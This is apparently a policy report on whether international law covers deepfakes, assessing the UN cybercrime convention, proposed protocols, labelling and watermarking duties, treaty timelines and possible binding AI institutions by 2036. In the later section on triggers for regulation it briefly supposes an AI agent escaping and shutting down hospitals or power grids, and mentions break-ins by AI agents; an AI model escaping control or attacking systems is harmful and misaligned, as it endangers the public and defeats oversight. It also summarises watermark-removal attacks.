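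Suppose a man uses an app to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a nude and posts it online. A prosecutor could point out that Article 16 covers recordings "made by any means", which might include software. The Dutch government, in its reply to the Council of Europe working group, took the general view that the technology used to make deepfakes does not exclude them from the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) also calls the convention technologically neutral, but adds that the conduct must still meet the elements of an offence.

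The man's deepfake probably does not meet those elements. The camera recorded a woman on a beach, in full view of other people, and never recorded her naked, so the recording was not private. The Indian law blog SPIL Mumbai also concludes that the article seems to cover only genuine private recordings. This is the better reading, especially since courts usually interpret criminal offences narrowly. It leads to an odd result if the man pastes his colleague's face onto a stolen private video of another woman. Sharing it could then be an offence against that woman, but not clearly against the colleague.

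The drafting history does little to settle the question. A draft note of May 2024, in the United Nations' *Interpretative notes on specific articles of the updated draft text*, explained that the draft of Article 16 "exclusively addresses" sharing without consent and that states remained free to act on related matters. The final notes do not discuss Article 16, but the article's last paragraph keeps that freedom. A state may also require proof that the offender intended to cause harm, which could excuse someone who shared a real image for money or as a joke.

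States can therefore criminalise sexual deepfakes of adults, and many have, but the convention probably does not oblige them to. This would also limit the help victims can expect from other countries, because the convention's duties on extradition and removing images apply only to offences established under it. For other crimes, parties must share electronic evidence only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. South Korea's seven-year maximum for making or distributing sexual deepfakes would meet that threshold if it ratified the convention, but the two-year maximum for images of adults under US federal law would not.

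The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers broader but weaker protection. It has more than 170 parties, including the United States and Russia, though China has signed without ratifying. Article 17 gives everyone a right to legal protection against interference with their privacy and unlawful attacks on their reputation. The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, concluded in 1988 that states must also protect people from private offenders. A country that gave a deepfake victim no remedy at all would probably be in breach. But the Covenant lets the country choose between criminal and civil law, and does not oblige foreign police to help. The Council of Europe's AI convention creates no criminal offences either.

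In January 2026 the working group asked its 19 national delegations how far existing treaties and other international instruments cover criminal deepfakes. Of the 16 that replied, only one answered "to a large extent", eight "to some extent", five "to a limited extent" and two "not at all". Yet half of the states that answered an earlier survey for the group reported investigations or court cases about crimes involving AI, and almost 80 per cent of the reported offences concerned sexual deepfakes or child abuse material.

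### A false video of a candidate before an election

A fake video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, posted two days before an election, is neither fraud nor forgery under the cybercrime convention, because nobody has taken any property or relies on the video for legal purposes. The convention would apply if the offender broke into a broadcaster's website to publish the video, but the offence would be the break-in.

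Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees genuine elections, and the Human Rights Committee advised in 1996 that voters should form their opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Article 17 also protects a candidate's reputation. However, Article 19 allows a government to restrict speech only through a clear law and only when necessary for a recognised purpose, such as protecting other people's rights. In 2011 the Committee added that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation.

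A narrow law against knowingly passing off a fake as real just before a vote could satisfy these conditions if it allowed satire. A general ban on false news probably could not, because it would let officials decide what is true during a campaign. Latvia made it an offence in 2024 to use deepfakes to influence elections. The Covenant permits carefully drafted laws of this kind but does not specifically require them.

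A foreign government that made the video might violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that unlawful intervention involves coercion, and governments disagree about whether deceiving voters is coercive. A 1936 League of Nations treaty is more directly relevant because it requires its parties to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcasters know, or ought to know, are false. But it was written with radio in mind, and Australia, France and the United Kingdom left it in the 1980s.

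### A faked surrender order

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a fabricated video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. People quickly recognised it as false. A more convincing fake could cause an army to lose a battle, but it would usually be lawful.

The main rule is in Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Both Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading an enemy to believe that they are entitled to protection under the law of war, or must give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Other tricks are lawful ruses, and the article's examples include misinformation, camouflage and decoys.

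The fake video misleads soldiers about their president's orders. They also expect the enemy to spare them once they lay down their arms. If the enemy takes them prisoner and treats them properly, it has not betrayed that expectation, and the video is a ruse. If the enemy shoots them after they surrender, it commits a war crime, however it persuaded them to give up.

The content of a deepfake can make its use in war unlawful. An army commits perfidy if it fakes a video of its own commander surrendering to draw enemy troops into the open and then kills them, or if it fakes a Red Cross promise of safe passage to ambush people who trust it. Article 39 forbids using the enemy's military emblems or uniforms to favour one's own operations. Read literally, this might cover a fake video of an enemy general in a realistic uniform, but the rule was written for soldiers who disguise themselves, and its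 application to video is unsettled.

### The dispute over surveillance

Human rights groups object most to the cybercrime convention's investigative powers, which extend far beyond the offences it defines. States must allow their police to search computers and collect electronic evidence of any crime. States must also be able to record in real time whom a suspect communicates with and, for serious crimes, what is said. They must require internet companies to keep this surveillance secret. The University of Navarra's *The UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) raises particular concern about authoritarian states.

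The convention requires parties to share evidence of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Thailand, which has signed the convention, punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. If it ratified, it could ask another party for the account records of someone who had posted a satirical deepfake of the king. But the convention might not help a woman targeted by a sexual deepfake if the maximum sentence for that crime in her country is two years.

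Defenders of the convention reply that its safeguards must be read together with its powers, as experts argued in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention*. A state can refuse to hand over evidence if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, and it need not help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Article 24 requires proportionality and, where appropriate, independent review. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, count it as a gain that these safeguards extend to international cooperation. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Iran, supported by Russia, India and others, tried to remove that paragraph but lost by 23 votes to 102, with 26 abstentions.

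Defenders are also right that the UN convention does not require mass surveillance. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* explains that states need only be able to act on individual requests, such as one to monitor a particular user. The Budapest Convention provides for similar powers, but states outside the Council of Europe can join it only by invitation, whereas the UN convention is open to every government.

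The safeguards work best when a government that respects rights receives a bad request, because it has good legal grounds to refuse. They do much less when two repressive governments want to help each other, since the convention permits but does not require refusal on political grounds. Independent review also depends on domestic law, which may not provide an independent judge. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, supported the paragraph Iran attacked but wanted Article 6 to name the Covenant as well. Negotiators agreed on a general reference to international human rights law instead.

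Outside scrutiny could make up for some of this weakness, but Anjum and Abdalla report that in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far campaign groups and other outsiders may take part in the conference that will review the convention's use. The disputed proposals include limits on referring to the situation in a particular country.

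## What would a treaty on synthetic media add?

A treaty on synthetic media could require states to criminalize sexual deepfakes of adults, which the cybercrime convention probably does not. It could also require them to make technology companies label AI-generated material and take down the most harmful fakes. No government appears to have proposed a separate treaty. Governments will discuss deepfakes in Vienna in January 2027, as one of many subjects in talks on a protocol to the cybercrime convention.

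### Few proposals for a treaty

*Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, offers one of the few plans for a dedicated agreement. It calls for a multilateral "Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement" that would require disclosure of synthetic content. It argues that European rules cannot fully address manipulation from abroad, so unlabelled fakes still cross borders freely. The article takes arms control and the Geneva Conventions as models, but these mainly bind governments and armies, while deepfakes can be made by anyone with a laptop.

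The Council of Europe has gone further than any UN body. Its working group on AI and criminal law chose deepfakes as its subject and, in a January 2026 survey, asked members what kind of instrument they wanted. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that 12 of the 16 states that replied supported an instrument, while Germany and the United Kingdom did not. Eleven states favoured a non-binding recommendation, four a protocol to an existing treaty and three a new convention (they could choose more than one). Norway thought deepfakes were too narrow a subject for a treaty, which might also take years to enter into force. The Council of Europe says the group is now preparing a recommendation.

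A separate Council of Europe project on foreign information manipulation could still lead to a framework convention. According to the Council of Europe, Moldova supports one, but Germany considers it unjustified at this stage.

### A protocol to the cybercrime convention

The General Assembly ordered talks on a protocol when it adopted the convention. The United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024) instructs the committee that wrote the convention to negotiate a protocol on "additional criminal offences as appropriate", in two sessions of ten days each. The first session runs from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). The talks may start slowly because governments have not agreed on rules of procedure for the conference of the convention's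 parties. GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, expects talks on a protocol to wait until they do.

All UN members can take part in drafting a protocol, but only the conference of the parties can adopt it. Under Article 62 of the convention, the conference cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties. Three states have ratified so far. The conference must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort it can adopt a protocol by a two-thirds vote. If there were exactly 60 parties and all were present, 40 could adopt it. Governments that worry about the content therefore have a reason to ratify early. The United States can take part in the drafting in Vienna, but it cannot vote on the protocol or become a party to it unless it joins the convention.

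Russia has submitted a full draft. In November a Foreign Ministry official, Grigory Lukyantsev, listed terrorism, extremism, mass disorder, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and unlawful uses of AI among the crimes it should cover, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. On 4 December another official, Pyotr Ilyichev, proposed focusing the January talks on criminal liability for malicious uses of AI, including making deepfakes, Lenta.ru reported.

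China proposes making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla. It also proposes that companies providing advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services. Such liability could help against apps that "undress" photographs, because their sellers need advertisements to find customers and payment companies to charge them.

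Other governments want a much narrower protocol or doubt the need for one. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* reports that the United States wants states to decide whether a protocol is necessary before discussing its contents, since the convention has not yet been tested in practice. Brazil supports the process but warns against offences that lack broad agreement. Britain would ask whether the convention falls short and, if so, whether other treaties fill the gap. By those two tests, a protocol is fairly easy to justify for sexual deepfakes of adults, but not for voice-cloning fraud, which the convention already covers.

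### An AI convention or technical standards

Labelling would fit better in a general AI convention than in a crime treaty, because the makers of AI tools must do it, not the police. States could put it in a chapter of the framework convention that Singapore wants to explore, or in a later protocol. But nobody is negotiating that convention, and a chapter on synthetic media would bring the dispute over censorship into talks on AI safety.

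Technical standards could spread without a new treaty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is working with two other standards bodies on ways to mark and authenticate media, in a project led by their partnership, the World Standards Cooperation (Biometric Update, *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat*). The standards are voluntary, but a government can write one into law. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A good standard could therefore bring national labelling laws closer together, though it could not create a crime or require police to cooperate.

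In July 2025 the ITU also recommended that social media platforms and other distributors use digital tools to verify images and videos before sharing them, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes* (2025).

The UN's broader guidance is vaguer. In the Global Principles for Information Integrity, issued in June 2024, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments, technology companies, advertisers and the media to avoid spreading disinformation and to be more transparent. Knowles (2024), in *UN releases global principles to tackle misinformation online*, notes criticism that the principles lack specific measures on deepfakes. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states called on companies to label and watermark AI-generated material.

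A newer coalition of some 20 countries, led by France, Spain and Kenya, works to protect children from harmful AI. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported in September that the coalition's plan for 2026 and 2027 includes joint work against deepfakes and AI-generated abuse images. None of these texts binds a state or a company.

### Four duties that already exist in national law

China, the European Union and the United States have already tried most of the rules a treaty would likely contain, so negotiators would not have to invent them.

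| Duty | Model | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Label and watermark synthetic media | China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 |
| | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep provenance records with files | California's law on large platforms (AB 853) | 1 January 2027 |
| Remove intimate fakes quickly | US Take It Down Act | 19 May 2026 for platforms |
| Ban tools made for intimate fakes | EU ban on "nudification" apps | 2 December 2026 |

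**Labelling.** China requires synthetic content to carry two labels, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's data that identifies the service that made it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. If that label is missing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected synthetic content. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must make their output detectable by machine, and professional users must disclose deepfakes. Artists have a lighter duty, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate, have no duty to disclose.

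A provenance record states where a file came from and how someone edited it. The best-known system belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or AI tool attaches a digitally signed record to the file, and if someone later changes the file without listing the change, the record no longer matches. The system can prove that a photograph is unaltered, but a missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot doesn't copy the record. California's law will require large platforms to show users any provenance data they find in posts.

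The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This helps victims more than a label would, since a nude marked "AI-generated" still humiliates the person in it. But the Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting, and a cautious company may delete lawful material to avoid a penalty. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself. A treaty could add a right of appeal and a penalty for dishonest requests.

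**Bans on tools.** The EU ban covers AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and for making child abuse material. A European Parliament committee received a draft proposal for such a ban on 2 February 2026, as Peralta Gutiérrez notes, and the ban began to apply only ten months later. Regulators can use it to remove an app from European app stores, but not to recall an open model that users have already downloaded. A treaty would therefore do more against commercial services than against skilled individuals.

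### Do labels and detectors work?

A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that people cannot see but software can detect. Someone can often erase it by altering the image slightly or having another AI model redraw it. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the winning team removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with almost no visible damage. UnMarker, an attack that researchers at the University of Waterloo published in 2025, can be used without knowing how the watermark works. It cut the detection rate to 43 per cent for the most resistant watermark they tried. People who run an open model on their own computers can sometimes delete the line of code that adds the watermark.

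Detectors look for signs of AI in the file itself, so they do not need the maker's cooperation, but they have performed badly outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on deepfakes circulating online in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The standard measure of how well the detectors told real from fake was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

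Even a better detector would be a poor basis for automatic removal. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 1 per cent are deepfakes, and its detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the real and the fake ones. It would flag 9,000 deepfakes and 99,000 genuine videos. A treaty that required platforms to delete whatever their software flagged would mostly remove real footage.

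Platforms' adoption of labelling is weak, but law could improve it. In 2025 the publication Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 30 per cent of them correctly. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Both tests came before the EU's labelling duty applied, so they show only what voluntary promises achieved. Platforms could do much better with the same technology if the law required them to keep and display these records.

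Romero-Moreno's *Deepfake detection in generative AI* examines detection, provenance and watermarking together as parts of a legal framework. Combining them is sensible because they fail in different ways. But labels mainly help people who want to be honest and catch those who are careless. A fraudster who clones a voice will not label the call, so the police will still need a law against the fraud itself.

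### Who decides what is false?

The strongest objection to a broad treaty is that governments would use it to punish truthful criticism. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. That December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin under that law to eight and a half years in prison for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. UN investigators and journalists had documented the killings.

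A protocol on false information would also weaken one of the convention's safeguards. A state can refuse to provide evidence about conduct that is legal at home, but each party to the protocol would have to make the conduct it covers a crime under its own law. A party could still refuse politically motivated requests.

While states were drafting the convention, China proposed making the "dissemination of false information" a crime, as reported in The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*, but negotiators dropped the proposal from the text. China's new proposal covers only falsehoods spread with AI. This barely narrows the offence, because so many people write with AI's help. A journalist who used a chatbot to edit an accurate report could face the charge if officials disputed the facts.

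Supporters of a broader rule can reasonably reply that a court can often determine from evidence whether a politician spoke the words in a video, which is a narrower question than whether an opinion about a war is true. A rule against passing off a fabricated recording as genuine would therefore be much safer than one against false information. Russia also complains of being a target, and Lenta.ru reports a Russian diplomat's warning about Western deepfakes of Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov. Satire would still be a problem under a rule limited to fabricated recordings. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech, including parody.

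### What a narrow treaty could do

The Council of Europe's survey shows that states agree most easily on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child abuse material. Twelve of the 16 states wanted an instrument to cover each of these, and ten wanted it to cover fraud. Only eight supported covering deepfakes that mislead the public and seriously affect democracy, public order or security. One of the others thought this idea so broad that it could interfere with freedom of expression. All 16 states are European, so UN members probably disagree more.

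A treaty limited to sexual images, child abuse and fraud would avoid most of the censorship problem. A court can decide whether a woman consented to an image, or whether a caller deceived a bank, without ruling on whether a political claim is true. Some disputes would remain. Governments have already disagreed over images of children who do not exist, and a badly drafted duty to remove content could also cover journalism or satire.

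A treaty would add the most for adults shown in sexual deepfakes. Fraud is already in the cybercrime convention, and child abuse material is partly covered there. European treaties already make it a crime to create AI-generated child abuse material, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). For adults, a short protocol could define the offence by the person an image appears to show, whether or not the image came from a camera. Police could then ask other parties for evidence and for help in removing copies abroad. The protocol could also make it a crime to sell apps designed to make such images.

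Such a narrow treaty would leave out the fakes that most worry governments. In 2023 a false image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices, and a fabricated video of a coup in France later spread widely on social media. The treaty would cover neither, though the image might count as market manipulation under national law if someone made it for profit. The treaty would also do little about deepfakes that governments order, since a state is unlikely to prosecute its own intelligence officers. Ukraine has asked for rules on states that make deepfakes as official policy. Such rules would need a treaty on how governments treat each other, and Russia and the Western countries would have to agree on what counts as interference.

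## What binding institutions could exist by 2036?

If the General Assembly orders talks on an AI treaty in December 2027 and they move at the median pace of seven earlier negotiations, governments would adopt the text in late 2031, and it would take effect in 2034 or 2035. A Security Council resolution or an agreement between the United States and China could come much sooner, because far fewer governments would have to agree.

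### How long treaties have taken

| Treaty | Mandate | Adopted | In force | Months from mandate to adoption | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | May 1981 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 46 | 42 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 30 | 16 |
| Climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 17 | 22 |
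| Chemical Weapons Convention | February 1984 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 102 | 56 |
| High seas treaty | June 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 96 | 31 |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | 42 | Over 18 so far |
| UN cybercrime convention | December 2019 | December 2024 | Not yet | 60 | Over 23 so far |

Here, "mandate" means the decision to start work on a treaty. For the ozone convention, that decision dates from 26 May 1981, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Working Group* (1983). Some starting dates are debatable. The General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop a high seas treaty but called the formal conference only in December 2017. Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts just over five years of negotiations, while IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* mentions nearly two decades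 of talks. A working group discussed chemical weapons from 1980, four years before full negotiations began. Using the other dates would not change the median.

The median time from mandate to adoption is 46 months. For the five treaties in force, the median time from adoption to entry into force is 31 months. The other two will almost certainly take longer, raising the median for all seven to between 31 and 42 months. At these medians, a treaty with a mandate in December 2027 would be adopted in October 2031 and enter into force between May 2034 and April 2035.

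These medians rest on very few cases, which vary widely. Negotiators finished the climate convention in 17 months, partly because they wanted it ready for the Earth Summit in Rio in June 1992. A treaty that matched the climate convention's pace would be in force by March 2031, but one as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would not enter into force until 2041. Three of the five completed treaties took less than nine years from mandate to entry into force, fast enough to meet a deadline at the end of 2036.

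The table is also too optimistic because it includes only negotiations that produced a treaty. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, and they still have no text.

Entry into force is also a poor guide to which states have joined, because most of these treaties needed between 20 and 65 ratifications from any states. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven, but those countries had to account for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the restricted chemicals. Negotiators of an AI treaty could set a similar condition based on computing power, but that would let the United States block the treaty.

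### How far AI could advance in the meantime

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the AI testing organisation METR estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, and count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

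At that rate, the length would grow about 7,000-fold in the 46 months a median negotiation takes. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but even at half the rate the length would grow about 84-fold, from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November 2026 to more than a year of full-time work. At the full rate, it would double nearly three times between the first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026 and the second in May 2027.

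A treaty that described today's models would be obsolete before anyone signed it. Negotiators can instead put technical limits in an annex that the parties update by vote, as the ozone treaties do. They can also avoid some of the wait for ratification, because Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. AI may also speed up drafting and translation, but most of the delay comes from governments that disagree and parliaments with other priorities.

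### The calendar from 2027

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General is due to take office |
| 18–29 January 2027 | First talks on a protocol to the cybercrime convention, Vienna |
| 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 | CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York |
| 2027–28 Assembly session | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
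| 2028 | The CCW expert group reports, and the parties decide what to do with its text |
| January 2029 | A new US president takes office |
| 2031 | Next CCW Review Conference |

The first date is already in doubt. By 4 December, the Security Council had held ten secret straw polls without agreeing on a successor to António Guterres, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven members in favour and four against, but two of the four were permanent members. Some diplomats expect a caretaker if the Council chooses nobody by the end of the month. A caretaker would find it harder to press governments for the AI safeguards that Guterres wants within a year.

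A new Secretary-General will also inherit plans with little money behind them. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced initiatives including a Global Fund for AI and a child safety pledge at the first Dialogue. The Assembly has to negotiate a budget under severe strain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026). The Center also notes that military AI still has no settled place in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

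The review of the Global Digital Compact is the most natural occasion for the Assembly to order negotiations on frontier AI, so December 2027 is a reasonable early date for a mandate. A Charter review conference is possible around 2030, but it is unlikely to produce amendments in force by 2036.

### Four possible institutions

| Institution | Legal basis | First step | Supporters it needs | Likeliest failure |
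|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with a small secretariat | A treaty negotiated under an Assembly mandate | A resolution that creates a negotiating committee, with a deadline and a voting rule | A large majority to adopt it, and a few rich states to pay | It takes effect but never gets a strong protocol |
| Council order to pass national laws | Chapter VII of the Charter | A draft by a permanent member | Nine Council members, with no veto | The United States vetoes it or reduces it to a recommendation |
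| US-China agreement, later opened to others | A written agreement between the two | A shared definition of an AI incident | Both presidents, then other AI producers | It stays bilateral or collapses in a wider quarrel |
| Narrow treaties among willing states | Separate treaties or protocols | An invitation from a host government | A few dozen states | The states that matter most do not join |

### A convention that leaves the hard part for later

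A framework convention would not need a large new organisation. When governments adopted the ozone convention, UNEP agreed to act as its secretariat and to help with the costs for the first two or three years, according to UNEP's *Final Act of the Conference of Plenipotentiaries* (1985). The UN's office for digital technology could do the same for an AI convention.

Negotiators can postpone the hardest question, but this can delay the whole treaty if states can't sign until it is settled. The pandemic agreement leaves the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs, and the vaccines made from them, to an annex. The World Health Assembly (2025) set up a group to write the annex, and states can't sign the agreement until it is finished. In May 2026 they gave themselves up to another year. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, then estimated that the agreement could be two to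 three years from taking effect, since it also needs 60 ratifications, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

An AI convention should open for signature before its first protocol is ready, as the ozone convention did in 1985. The ozone negotiators had not settled their hardest question either, but they authorised a conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987", and governments met that date.

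### A Security Council order modelled on resolution 1540

The Security Council can work much faster than a treaty conference. It adopted resolution 1373 on terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1540 took seven months. President George W. Bush proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004. In between, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad.

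Resolution 1540 works through national law. It required every state to outlaw weapons of mass destruction in private hands, secure dangerous materials, control exports, and report within six months to a committee of the Security Council. The committee can give advice and arrange help, but it can't punish a state for doing too little, and some governments took more than a decade to send their first report.

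A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make developers guard their most dangerous models against theft, test whether the models help people make biological weapons, and warn other countries when an AI agent escapes.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however. In 2004 the permanent five were ordering other countries to control something they already controlled themselves, whereas an AI resolution would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. India and others also objected in 2004 that fifteen governments were making law for everyone, and that complaint would be louder if the law concerned a large civilian industry.

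Resolution 1540 already forbids helping private groups develop biological weapons, whatever tools they use. As a smaller first step, the Council could ask the 1540 committee, whose mandate runs until November 2032, to advise states on how to apply that rule to AI models. The United States might accept this more easily because it would create no new institution.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

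The two governments could sign a binding agreement without the US Senate's approval, since American presidents often make international agreements on their own authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how other countries might then join. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The agreement never took effect, but it helped settle what the two largest owners of these weapons could accept. Negotiators finished the global treaty in September 1992.

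The most likely subject of a binding agreement on AI is a duty to report incidents, but a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could end the talks at any time.

### Treaties among the willing

Small groups of committed states have made treaties within one to four years, so negotiating in such a group is the fastest route to a new treaty. Autonomous weapons are the best candidate for this approach. According to Løvold, a dozen states backed a one-year deadline for a protocol at the CCW Review Conference in November 2026. Any of them could host separate talks if the CCW fails again in 2028, though the main drone exporters might stay away.

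A protocol on sexual deepfakes might attract more of the large countries, but the cybercrime convention needs 60 parties before they can adopt one, and it is still far short of that number. Meduza reported that the Russian government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Ratification by Russia, the convention's chief sponsor, could encourage some governments to follow and make others more suspicious.

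### What moved governments on ozone and chemical weapons

Governments adopted the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Popular accounts often credit the hole with producing the ozone treaties, which doesn't quite fit these dates. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that common industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer. UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* describes how companies disputed the theory for years while estimates of the damage rose and fell. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had proved what caused the hole.

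The ozone hole added urgency, but American interests had also changed. The United States had banned the gases in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and its companies expected more rules at home. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. The American government then pushed for much deeper cuts than the Europeans wanted. Better evidence later helped bring in the rest of the world. At a London conference in March 1989, 20 more countries signalled that they would join both treaties, according to UNEP's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*.

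The treaty on chemical weapons followed a similar pattern. In March 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in Halabja, but negotiators needed more than four years after that to finish the treaty because they had to wait for the two main powers. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections at short notice in 1987, after long resisting them. In May 1991, just after a war in which American troops had feared an Iraqi gas attack, President George H. W. Bush stopped insisting that the United States could keep some chemical weapons until other countries had joined the treaty and could retaliate with them.

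The treaty's trade restrictions then helped to bring the United States in. By late 1996 enough other states had ratified the treaty to fix the date when it would take effect. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American chemical companies lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

In both cases a disaster or a frightening discovery mattered most when a leading power already had some reason to want common rules. Such events can also lead to action very quickly if an institution already exists. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. By 14 September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and on 27 September the Security Council made it binding. This was possible within six weeks because Syria could join an existing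 treaty, and an organisation with trained inspectors was already in place. This is the best argument for creating a weak AI convention before a crisis.

### What might do the same for AI

An epidemic started with the help of an AI model would be the clearest case for a Council order, because every government would feel threatened and none would have to give up a military weapon. An escaped agent that shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries would make a strong case for compulsory warnings. Such a rule would require governments only to share information, like the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, and this is much easier to accept than a limit on what they may build.

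The United States could also change its position without a disaster. If Chinese models caught up with American ones, Washington might see a limit on both countries as safer than an unrestrained race. Strict American laws could also give the leading AI companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign rivals, as such laws did for DuPont. Some of these companies' executives already ask for international standards, although, unlike DuPont, the companies have no substitute product to sell instead.

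A crisis could easily push governments the other way. They might not agree on whether a model, its user or a hostile state was to blame. A country attacked with AI might decide that it needed more powerful AI to defend itself, and keep the details secret. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to a Security Council meeting but no resolution.

Covid-19 is the strongest reason for doubt. It killed millions of people worldwide and reached nearly every country, and within two years governments agreed to negotiate a treaty. More than six years after the emergency began, no state can yet sign that treaty. The disaster did not settle who would share what with whom, and an AI treaty would face a similar argument over access to models and computing power.

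### How likely is each outcome?

No published forecast appears to give a probability for a binding UN agreement on AI by 2036, so the percentages below are the author's judgements. The outcomes overlap, so the figures do not add up to 100.

| In force by the end of 2036 | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| UN cybercrime convention | 90% |
| At least one new narrow treaty or protocol on autonomous weapons or deepfakes | 55% |
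| UN framework convention on AI | 30% |
| The same convention, with both the United States and China as parties | 10% |
| US-China agreement on AI that other states have joined | 15% |
| Security Council order requiring national laws on AI | 15% |
| International inspectors with access to American and Chinese data centres | 5% |

A framework convention has an estimated 30 per cent chance of being finished by the 2036 deadline. This assumes an even chance that the Assembly gives a mandate by the end of 2028, and a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time if it does, since three of the five completed treaties would have met the deadline if their mandates had come in December 2027. The 60 per cent figure leaves out negotiations that failed, so the overall chance may be lower, but it could be higher if a crisis speeds up the talks.

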